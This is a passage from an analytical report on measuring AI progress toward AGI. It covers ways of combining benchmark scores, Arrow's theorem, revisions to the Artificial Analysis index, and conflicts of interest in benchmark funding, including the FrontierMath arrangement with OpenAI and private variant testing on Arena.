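The equal weights are meant to reward breadth, but they make the score depend on how the group divided the mind into domains. Three of the ten domains concern memory. If the group had combined long-term storage and retrieval into one domain, GPT-5 would have scored 61% instead of 57%. PeerBench's test weights don't solve this, because they reflect reviewers' judgments of a test's quality, not how much memory should count towards general intelligence.

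Because the group's pass mark is 100%, the choice of averaging rule doesn't affect whether a model passes. A model can average 100% only by scoring 100% in every domain, and then all four rules in the first table give the same result. Below 100%, the rule determines how close to AGI a model appears to be. A score of 57% makes a model seem a little over halfway there largely because the score is an arithmetic mean.

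### Penalizing uneven abilities

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that an arithmetic mean lets strength in one domain make up for a complete lack of ability in another. He argues that general intelligence doesn't work this way. Human reasoning depends on working memory, for example, and the weakest part of a complex machine often limits the whole.

Fourati's alternative uses generalized means, a family of averages that includes all four rules in the first table. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is

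M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The number p controls how much a high score can compensate for a low one. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and at p = −1 the harmonic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p approaches −∞. Models A and B tie at a p of about 0.59, with A ahead at higher values and B ahead at lower ones.

Fourati calculates the mean for every value of p from −1 to 1, then averages the results. On this measure, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (His starting figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the one Hendrycks and colleagues give.) Model A would get about 53%, and B would stay at 62%.

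A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other nine scores are, and the formula for negative p would divide by zero. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. If he had used 1% instead, GPT-5's overall result would have been about 36%, not 24%. Nobody can measure long-term memory precisely enough to tell whether a model has a millionth or a hundredth of human ability.

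Fourati also considers a hypothetical model that raises GPT-5's score for long-term memory storage from 0% to 30% and changes nothing else. The arithmetic mean would rise by three points, while his own measure would more than double, to about 55%. He considers this a strength, since the model would have fixed its worst weakness. But it also means that a small disagreement about how to test one domain could change the overall score more than years of progress in the other nine.

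As support, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to the scores of about 10% and 18% that versions of the model got on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. This is weak evidence because a percentage on a puzzle test depends on how hard the puzzles are, so an easier or harder set would have supported a different measure.

His basic objection is still good, at least for definitions that require ability in every domain. If AGI means matching a well-educated adult in all of them, excellent mathematics shouldn't make up for an inability to remember the previous day. The arithmetic mean makes more sense for an employer who wants to know how much of a varied workload a model can handle and can give the rest to someone else.

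### Letting benchmarks vote

All these averages assume that a point on one test is worth as much as a point on another. That is doubtful when one test consists of chemistry questions and the other of video games. An alternative is to ignore the size of the scores and treat each benchmark as a voter that ranks the models. *Metritocracy* (2025) describes several such proposals, most borrowed from elections.

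The simplest rule is to compare the models in pairs and let the majority of benchmarks decide. Suppose three benchmarks rank three models as follows:

| Benchmark | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose model A beats model B on benchmarks 1 and 3, B beats model C on benchmarks 1 and 2, and C beats A on benchmarks 2 and 3. Each model loses to another on two of the three benchmarks, so a majority vote produces no best model, even though each benchmark ranks the models consistently. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

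This kind of cycle also occurs with real data. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) examined results from HELM, a project that records several measurements each time a model takes a test. On formal logic questions, GPT-4 was the most accurate, followed by Qwen1.5 and then GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers, followed by GPT-4 and then Qwen1.5. If accuracy, speed and brevity each get one vote, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4.

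Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of 57 subjects. But they tried different sets of three measurements and counted a subject if any set produced a cycle. Few people would also give brevity as much weight as accuracy in a test for AGI. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found no cycles among four models on one financial dataset, and three voting rules agreed once the analysis was limited to reliable measurements. It cautions that cycles are more likely with more models and more varied tasks, and a test of general ability would have both.

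Another rule, the Borda count, avoids cycles by giving a model points for every model it beats on each benchmark. In the example with A, B and C, all three tie. But a model's position can depend on which other models are in the ranking. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on world history questions by accuracy, speed and brevity, and then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than any of them. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude down the speed ranking without affecting GPT-3.5. Claude fell from third place overall to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. A company could in principle hurt a competitor by entering an extra model that nobody would want to use.

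### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can avoid all such problems. In terms of benchmarks, his theorem applies when there are at least three models and at least two benchmarks, and when the rule has to produce a consistent overall ranking from any combination of individual rankings. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

- If every benchmark ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
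- The order of A and B depends only on how the benchmarks rank those two, and not on any third model.
- No single benchmark always decides the result.

Pairwise majority voting meets the three conditions but can produce a cycle instead of a consistent ranking. The Borda count always gives a consistent ranking but breaks the second condition, as in the Llama 2 example.

Some rankings of AI models are not arbitrary, despite the theorem. If one model comes first on every benchmark, any reasonable rule will put it first. The theorem also applies to rules that must work for every conceivable set of rankings, while real benchmarks often agree with one another. Gordienko and colleagues identify patterns of agreement that make cycles impossible. In one pattern, the models can be arranged along a line, for instance from small and fast to large and accurate. Each measurement has a best point on that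 line, and models rank lower on it the further they are from that point. This pattern held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measurements that they tested, or about 41%.

Arrow's theorem also applies to rankings rather than scores. *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes Arrow's setting from one that Amartya Sen studied in 1970, in which each voter gives every option a number. An average of scores can meet all three conditions, because the order of A and B depends only on their scores. But averaging again assumes that a point means the same on every test. Without that assumption, stretching one benchmark's scale could change the winner.

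Zhang and Hardt (2024) applied the theorem to benchmarks that combine many tasks and, according to Gordienko and colleagues, found a trade-off between diversity and stability. If ten tests rank the models the same way, adding another model won't change their order, but nine of the tests are redundant. Each test adds information when the tests disagree, but small changes can then reorder the models. A measure of AGI has to be diverse because it is supposed to measure breadth, so its rankings will probably be less stable than those of a narrow test.

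The voters can also be people. On LMArena, users compare two models' answers and pick the better one, and a statistical model turns their choices into a single ranking. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) points out that this can fail a large minority with different tastes. If 60% of users like concise models and 40% like creative ones, the top three places might all go to concise models, and a user who likes creative models and tries only those three might conclude that no good model exists. These votes measure user preference rather than general intelligence, but a ranking based on benchmarks can neglect a minority of abilities in the same way.

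### Estimating one underlying ability

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index deals with a different problem, which is that models take different tests. Old models never took the newest benchmarks, and hardly anyone runs new models on the oldest. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is roughly

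score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, it scores 50%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, a model with a capability of 2.5 would score about 82%, and one with a capability of 3 about 95%.

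The capabilities and difficulties aren't known in advance, so a computer estimates them together, adjusting them until the formula's predictions come as close as possible to the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models scored on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models scored on both.

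The main assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues consider this a useful simplification, though they say outright that it isn't true. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains about 81% of the variation between models on average. Some of the remaining variation comes from systematic differences that a single score leaves out. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that asks where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern.

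The method also inherits any problems with the original scores, many of which came from outside sources that used different harnesses. The index covers only abilities that somebody has tested. If none of the benchmarks measured long-term memory storage, GPT-5's zero in that domain would not lower its estimated capability.

Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. These numbers are arbitrary and the scale has no maximum, so no score corresponds to AGI. The scale is more useful for judging the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues suggest measuring differences in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", and by their estimate OpenAI's o1-mini was about half a jump above GPT-4. Google DeepMind paid for the study, and two of its five authors worked there. However, the code is public, so anyone can rerun the calculation with other benchmarks.

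### An index that changed five times in ten months

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a simpler measure, a weighted average of about ten tests. Journalists often quote it to say which model is best. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself and replaces those that have become too easy, which changes what the score means.

According to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index replaced three older tests with harder ones in January 2026, and the top score dropped from 73 to 50. The drop came from the harder tests, since no model had become worse. The blogger datamager tried to use the index to measure how much AI had improved, and noticed that the best score had fallen from 69 to 61 while OpenAI's models went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6.

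More changes followed:

| Version | Month in 2026 | Main changes | Weight of private tests or hidden answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | June | More weight on tasks with many steps and tools | 20% |
| 4.2 | September | Added two tests of office work and long documents, dropped GPQA Diamond | 40% |
| 4.3 | September | Newer programming test, and AutomationBench for office workflows | 45% |
| 5.0 | October | Dropped GDPval and Humanity's Last Exam, among others; added harder tests of science, programming and knowledge | 60% |

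Version 4.1 lowered some models' scores much more than others'. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists the scores from 7 June, just before the change, and Artificial Analysis (2026) published new ones on 16 June. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 61.4 to 56 and GPT-5.5 from 60.2 to 55. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 57.2 to 46, so the gap between it and Opus grew from about four points to ten. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* had reported in February that Gemini was weaker than its competitors at practical tasks of the kind that gained weight in June. Among Chinese models, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro went from leading DeepSeek V4 Pro to trailing it by two points. MEO's list doesn't give the models' reasoning settings, so different settings may account for part of these changes.

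Artificial Analysis had reasonable grounds for these changes. It dropped GPQA Diamond in September because the test was saturated, and used a larger share of private tests to make the index harder to game. It also said it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches. Even so, version 4.2 came out the day after GPT-6 Astra, so the index's scale had already changed by the first full day of argument about the "AGI era".

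Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the largest change of the year, gave 60% of the weight to private test sets or tests with hidden answers. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that the gap between the leader and the best model with public weights grew from three points to twelve. The twelve-point figure understates the gap because it counts Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had not yet released the weights. The best model with released weights scored 32, which was 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

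According to IT之家, a Chinese technology site, the new version removed points that developers had gained by optimizing for public questions. Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* says instead that secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks suit expensive American models. The scores can't show which explanation is right, because version 5 changed both the subject matter and the secrecy of the tests. A fairer check for optimization would compare each model's results on public and private questions of the same type and difficulty.

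### Weights that the table of weights doesn't show

A test's published weight is a poor guide to its influence, because a saturated test can keep its weight and have almost no effect on the ranking. GPQA Diamond made up 6% of version 4.1 of the index, but the six models in OpenAI's launch comparison scored within 3.4 points of each other on it, so the test could separate their index scores by at most 0.2 points.

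The index also depends on how each component's results are scaled. AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of version 5, rates models' work on simulated office projects using Elo, the rating system used in chess. Artificial Analysis converts this rating to a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would have doubled that to 1.5 points, but the table would still have listed the weight as 15%. The choice of grader also affects scores. In August, Artificial Analysis made an update that mainly replaced the AI models that grade the answers, and scores rose slightly.

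These details can change which model ranks first. In Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon leads version 5 with 59 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 57. If Artificial Analysis moved 5% of the total weight from a test on which Gemini led Claude by 20 points to one on which they were equal, Gemini's one-point lead over Claude would disappear.

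Frequent changes also make the index unsuitable for following progress over several years. The environmental group Globaia used it for a chart of AI progress until November 2026, then switched to Epoch's index because Artificial Analysis had rescored only the newest models for version 5. Epoch's scores also change by a few points whenever it adds data, but it recalculates old and new models together. Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index, which its *AI Trends* describes as an estimate of general capability based on the same family of methods.

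### A profile or a single number

Publishers could also show a profile, with one score per ability, instead of a total. Gemini 4 Carbon led by one point overall and came first on four of the nine tests, including one that penalizes false statements. But Tom's Hardware reports that it was behind Claude at programming and behind three other companies' models on knowledge work. Someone choosing a model to write software would learn more from the profile than from the total.

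Readers can also make some comparisons from a profile without a rule for combining the scores. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, and better in seven, so any sensible rule will give it an overall score at least as high as GPT-4's. Readers need a rule only for questions such as how far ahead GPT-5 is, or whether it is better than a model with different strengths.

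Nguyen (2026) suggests in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that arguments about whether language models are intelligent would be more precise if people had separate words for performance, reasoning, efficiency and the other things they mean by intelligence. Similar reasoning supports giving each ability its own score, as a profile does.

But a company can advertise the one row of a profile in which it leads and leave out the others, which is harder to do with a total that someone else calculates. Someone also has to decide what the rows should be, and each row is usually an average itself. In the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, general knowledge combines five parts, including science, history and culture, so a model can have a gap in one of them and still get a respectable domain score.

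Publishing both a total score and a profile helps if readers can see how the two are related. Raschka shows each model's Artificial Analysis total beside his own four-part profile and warns readers not to try to reconstruct the total from the profile.

For a yes-or-no verdict on AGI, requiring a model to reach a pass mark in every domain would fit most people's idea of "general" better than averaging its scores. But this rule is sensitive to test errors. If a model is good enough in all ten domains, but each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it, the model will pass all ten only about 60% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Testers would have to allow repeat attempts, but limit them so that a weak model couldn't pass by luck.

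A group should report the scores that the main alternative rules would give, as well as the score from the rule it fixed in advance. In the first example, it would report that model A gets 68% by the arithmetic mean, 52.5% by the geometric mean and 20% in its weakest domains. A reader who saw all three figures would be unlikely to believe that A was two thirds of the way to AGI.

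## Who owns, pays for and has access to the tests

The owner of a test decides which questions to ask, which harness to use, how to combine the results and when to publish them. The owner needs access to the models and money to write the questions. AI vendors can supply both, and most organizations that run well-known tests rely on them for at least one.

### Six kinds of owner

| Body | Owner | Main sources of money | Who can change the rules | What vendors supply |
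|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize Foundation | Non-profit | Its founders in 2024, later also other donors | A three-person board | Models |
| Epoch AI | Non-profit research institute | Philanthropy and contracts | Epoch AI, within the terms of its contracts | Models, money and expertise |
| MLCommons | Consortium of companies and universities | Members' dues | Working groups of members | Dues, staff time and test results |
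| Arena (formerly LMArena) | Private company | Investors and customers | The company | Models, often before release, and revenue |
| Kaggle | Google | Google | Google | The platform itself |
| UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart | Governments | Taxes | Ministers and officials | Models, under voluntary agreements |

François Chollet, Mike Knoop and Greg Kamradt are the only board members of the ARC Prize Foundation, which began work in April 2024. According to the foundation's tax filing for that year, which Siviq reproduces, nobody outside the board elects its members or has to approve its decisions.

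ARC Prize reports that Chollet and Knoop were its only funders in 2024. Its tax filing withholds donors' names, but the figures are consistent with this account. When a charity calculates how much of its support comes from the general public, American tax rules count each large donor's contributions only up to 2% of its total support. The foundation's total was $1,100,498, so each large donor would count for $22,010. It reported public support of $44,020, exactly twice that amount, as would be expected if two donors had given the entire $1.1 million in contributions.

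Founders who pay for the work themselves don't have to please a vendor, but Chollet and Knoop also founded Ndea, a company that is trying to build AGI. The foundation's policy requires board members to disclose conflicts of interest and lets the board decide how to handle them. Kamradt would be the only board member without a stake in a decision that affected Ndea. According to the filing, an unnamed "unrelated party" paid Kamradt for his full-time work as president.

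Epoch AI got most of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, according to Feedbagel's *Epoch AI criticized for delayed disclosure of OpenAI funding for FrontierMath benchmark*, a summary of a report from January 2025. Epoch AI has also done paid work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

MLCommons is best known for MLPerf, which tests how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Competing companies such as Nvidia, Google and Intel belong to MLCommons and help to write the rules, and companies that submit results can challenge one another's before publication. MLPerf is a useful example of shared ownership, but it measures speed, which is much easier to define than general intelligence.

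Google owns Kaggle, the platform that hosted DeepMind's 2026 contest for new benchmarks. Independent bodies also use Kaggle. ARC Prize (2025) held its own competition there, and entrants had to stay within the platform's computing limits.

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both focus on security risks, such as a model's ability to hack computers, and neither certifies AGI.

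Arena has changed the most. It started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company called LMArena in 2025. CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise* reports that it raised $100 million that May and $150 million the following January. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* describes a third round, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures. Both firms have also invested in companies that Arena ranks, Lightspeed in Anthropic and Khosla in OpenAI.

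Since September 2025, Arena has sold evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. LMArena (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with, and *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* (Roof and Drew) adds Microsoft. Arena's annualized revenue reached $100 million in June 2026. The research firm Sacra infers from the rapid growth that the early revenue came from a small number of AI labs and large businesses. So some of the companies near the top of Arena's public ranking are probably also among its most important customers.

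### How vendors can influence a test

A testing organization that takes a vendor's money has a reason to avoid upsetting that vendor, even if the vendor never asks for anything. The pressure is greater when the vendor can easily cut its payments. Arena charges by usage, according to Sacra, so a large lab could reduce its spending without waiting for a subscription to end.

Early access to a model can matter as much as money, because evaluators need it to publish results on launch day and only the vendor can provide it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI tested GPT-5 on Arena under the codename "summit" before releasing it. The ARC Prize Foundation published its GPT-6 Astra scores on launch day, so it must also have had early access. A vendor could give friendly evaluators early access and make critics wait until most journalists had finished writing about the model.

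Running the tests also takes a lot of computing. By the foundation's figures, its 12 runs of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $358,500 in total, more than the $290,559 it spent on everything in 2024. A small organization that wants to test expensive models has to raise much more money or accept free computing, and the easiest company to ask is the one that sells the model. Free credits are worth as much as a cash donation, so a test's published accounts should include them.

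Vendors can also benefit from test data. ARC Prize requires them to agree not to retain the semi-private puzzles they receive. Arena, by contrast, has a policy, dated April 2026, of giving vendors conversations from tests of their unreleased models so that they can improve those models. This also helps vendors do better on the next test.

Appointments can give donors direct influence over benchmarks. In early 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation's donation page offered select donors places on advisory groups that would contribute to the criteria for future benchmarks, and said significant contributors might also join the board. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google who was supporting the foundation personally, endorsed it on the page. There is no sign that a vendor has bought a board seat, but the offer did not exclude vendors.

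Vendors can also give a test publicity. AI labs routinely cite Arena's rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web (2026), and this free advertising helps Arena attract users and customers. A vendor can publicize only the benchmarks on which its model does well, and it can quote evaluators selectively, as OpenAI did with Kamradt's praise for Astra.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath as a test made up of unpublished problems that would be hard even for mathematicians. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders and chose OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise.

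OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except that Epoch would withhold the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result. But it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, so it couldn't offer OpenAI's competitors the same access.

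The contract also prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly without permission. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but didn't receive it until shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reports that o3 scored just over 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support at that point, but not that OpenAI owned the problems or had access to the solutions.

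Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about the arrangement. An Epoch contractor complained about this in a January 2025 LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Tamay Besiroglu, an associate director of Epoch, apologized and explained that the contract had limited what Epoch could disclose. But the contract had allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, even if it couldn't say which one.

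Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that a hidden set of problems let Epoch check models independently. *bruce's Shortform* pointed out, citing a post by Epoch's Elliot Glazer, that the hidden set did not exist yet. Epoch later confirmed that it was still finalizing the set.

Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and asked whether the company had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. An OpenAI employee denied that the company had used them to guide o3's development at all. Outsiders have no evidence that this is false, but they had no way to check it. A company can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by using it to choose between versions of a model.

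The 50 hidden problems could reveal only a large advantage. If a model can solve 25% of both the 250 known problems and the 50 hidden ones, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points between its scores on the two sets. OpenAI would also see the statements of the hidden problems, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish this information without waiting for a complaint. It also contacted existing contributors individually. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Besiroglu conceded Epoch "should have pushed harder" to be able to disclose the partnership from the start. These changes improved disclosure, but OpenAI kept ownership of the problems and commissioned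 a harder set.

### Private testing on Arena

In the other prominent case, vendors had an advantage on a test they didn't own. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Arena using records of about two million "battles", or votes between two anonymous models. The records covered 243 models from 42 organizations between January 2024 and April 2025.

Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each model a strength π. The probability that model i beats model j is

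π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Arena publishes each model's strength on a scale like the one used in chess. On this scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its battles, ignoring ties.

Eight of the 13 researchers worked for Cohere, an AI vendor that had submitted its own models to Arena. They disclose this and say that the study grew out of their experience. Cohere had an interest in showing that the ranking was unfair to it, but it also had data that other critics lacked, including almost 200,000 prompts that Arena had sent to Cohere's models.

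To find unreleased models, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Another 16 from Meta were on Arena's separate ranking for models that process images. They found none from academic labs.

The researchers identified these variants by asking each anonymous model who made it. TechCrunch notes that a model can give the wrong answer. But Sara Hooker, one of the researchers, told TechCrunch that LMArena hadn't disputed the preliminary findings when her group shared them.

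Companies could withdraw a privately tested version without publishing its score. A company could therefore test many versions and release only the one voters liked best, while a company that didn't know about private testing had a single attempt.

Singh and colleagues also found large differences in access to data. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models from various developers shared 29.7%. Several of Arena's practices contributed to this. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all battles, but no model from the start-up Reka ever exceeded 3.3%. Arena had also stopped showing users 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. It was somewhat more likely to withdraw open models in this way than proprietary ones.

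To find out whether the data was valuable, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much Arena data they included. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% when it made up 30% of the training mixture, and to 49.9% at 70%.

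Scores on the MMLU exam questions fell slightly, from 66.5% to 64.4% and 65.9%. Training on the Arena data therefore seems to have made the model produce answers that Arena's users, or at least GPT-4o, rate more highly, without improving its general knowledge.

### How much the best of many variants gains

If a vendor tests N variants whose measured ratings vary with a standard deviation of σ, the best one will typically score

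average + c × σ

where c grows with the number of variants. It is about 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of Meta's 27 variants would therefore score about 20 points above their average.

The size of the advantage depends mainly on σ, and nobody outside the companies knows its value for their variants. Singh and colleagues estimated the advantage with a simulation, but their paper reports the result inconsistently. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20, even though more variants should produce a larger gain.

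Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the variation in their simulation arbitrarily. It put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of about 5. Arena added that even this gain would disappear as new users voted.

If 27 identical models take a test, one will come first by chance, and its rating will fall back as more votes come in. But variants can also differ in ways that voters notice, such as how friendly or detailed their answers are. If a vendor picks a variant because voters prefer its style, more votes will confirm the preference.

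Cohere's researchers tried both situations on the real site. They submitted the same model twice, and it received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Given the uncertainty in these ratings, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so Arena was right to describe the 17-point gap as ordinary noise. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. This 38-point gap is less likely to be due to chance alone.

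Arena considers it a good thing if private testing helps companies find the models that people prefer. That is reasonable for a product, but the rating becomes less useful as evidence of general ability when a company has chosen its model to suit the voters.

Meta entered an "experimental" version of Llama 4 on Arena's leaderboard, which it had customized to appeal to people, rather than the version that developers could download. Arena said in a statement that Meta should have made this clearer (reproduced in Willison, 2025). It then published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and promised to tighten its rules.

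### Arena's reply and its new rules

Arena denied that it had a secret policy or gave large labs preferential treatment. It had published rules on unreleased models in March 2024, and said that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena's systems could handle. It had also helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere submitted private variants only as experiments for their study, and count four of them on the main leaderboard.

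Some of the disagreement about data came from definitions. Arena objected to a claim that open models received only 8.8% of the battles and said the true figure was 40.9%. The paper reports 8.9%, but only for fully open-source models, and lists open-weight models separately at 29.7%. Together they make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena also stressed that it published scores only for models that vendors had released. This answer disappointed Willison because it didn't address the main complaint, that vendors could choose the model with the best score and leave the others unpublished.

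Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations. Arena's rules of April 2026 follow some of them:

| Recommendation | Rule in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted; vendors receive these scores privately and can withdraw a variant |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Not adopted; the only limit is Arena's capacity |
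| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | Not adopted |
| Choose models for battles more fairly | Partly adopted; released models usually have equal chances, but new and leading ones may get more |
| Publish a full list of retired models | Adopted |

LMArena changed its rule for choosing models for battles in stages. Under its September 2025 policy, higher-rated models still appeared more often. By April 2026, models normally had an equal chance of being chosen, which should reduce the difference in data between leading models and the rest.

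Arena also introduced a "preliminary" label for models it had tested before release. The label stays until enough new votes come in. If journalists mention it, the label addresses the luck in a launch-day score, but not a vendor's choice of a variant that suits Arena's voters.

Other changes respond more directly to the Llama 4 episode. A vendor that gives users early access to a model under its own name must now confirm in writing that it intends to release an identical one. It must also keep the model available for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, Arena removes the score until it can test the new version.

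LMArena's rules on sharing data have become less specific. In its earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised vendors samples of up to 20% of the votes on an unreleased model, but the current policy gives no percentage. The old limit may have made little difference to large vendors, because a company that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt that users send to that model.

### The case for involving vendors

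Vendors control the best models until release, so evaluators who refused to cooperate with them could start testing only after the launch, when the company had already made its claims. An announcement such as Brockman's would then go unchecked for days or weeks. Testing before release also gives the vendor time to fix problems the evaluator finds.

Vendors also have expertise that outsiders lack. OpenAI's employees traced part of their model's low ARC-AGI-3 score to the harness. OpenAI stood to gain from a higher score, but it was right about how the software worked. An evaluator who ignored its explanation would have kept testing the model in an unrealistic way.

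Good tests cost money that funders other than AI developers may not provide. Epoch had support from Open Philanthropy and still needed OpenAI to pay for FrontierMath. Epoch argues that industry sponsors make a benchmark more influential, since developers are more likely to attend to a test they helped create. FrontierMath has since been useful to people with no connection to OpenAI, and it might have been much smaller without OpenAI's money.

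Even Singh and colleagues accept that there are good reasons for private testing. The Decoder reports that LMArena tried to meet every request for private tests within its capacity. A developer can learn from these tests that a model annoys users or handles some languages badly, and users benefit if the developer fixes these problems.

These are good arguments for letting vendors provide models, money and technical advice, but weaker ones for letting a vendor own the questions, keep its funding secret or hide its unsuccessful attempts. OpenAI could have paid for FrontierMath without receiving the solutions, and Meta could have tested 27 variants and let Arena publish all 27 scores after the launch. Some vendors might have refused these terms, but an evaluator has to propose them to find out.

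### What might reduce vendors' influence

A shared fund would make a test less dependent on any single company. If ten vendors each paid a tenth of the budget, the test could continue with less money after losing one of them. MLCommons has supported MLPerf in roughly this way for years. Competitors also have a good reason to look for mistakes in each other's results. But all of them might prefer a test that makes AGI look close, and competition between them would not prevent that.

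Public funding avoids commercial pressure but brings political risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order required AI companies to share the results of safety tests with the US government before releasing new models. Meyer reports that President Trump revoked the order, and with it the requirement, on his first day back in office in January 2025. The American testing institute survived under a new name, but it depends on companies cooperating voluntarily.

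Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Epoch adopted it after the FrontierMath dispute, and later disclosed that Google DeepMind had paid for its study on combining benchmarks. Readers can then judge a result with the funding in mind, but they can't tell from disclosure alone whether the funding changed the result. Disclosure also doesn't end suspicion. Critics blamed the Open Source Initiative's known sponsors for the definition of open-source AI.

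Arena already lets every developer test private variants, but a company with 27 versions of a model benefits much more than a university lab with one. A limit of three variants per developer would be fairer, though large companies could still choose their three after extensive private testing elsewhere. Even without a limit, publishing the number of variants tested next to the winning variant's score would help readers allow for the advantage.

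The ARC Prize Foundation applies a stricter version of equal access. It counts a score as verified only if the foundation itself produced it on hidden tasks, so vendors can't submit their own results for the official ranking. This gives outsiders a consistent set of scores but also gives the foundation a lot of power over which models to test and when.

Rotating boards are largely untested for AI benchmarks. A foundation could give board members a single fixed term, let outside groups fill some seats, and exclude anyone who has recently worked for a vendor. This would make it harder for founders or donors to control the rules indefinitely. But many people who understand these models well work for vendors or might want to later, and a board member who hopes for a job at OpenAI may be reluctant to offend it.

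## What follows from a score in contracts, law and public debate

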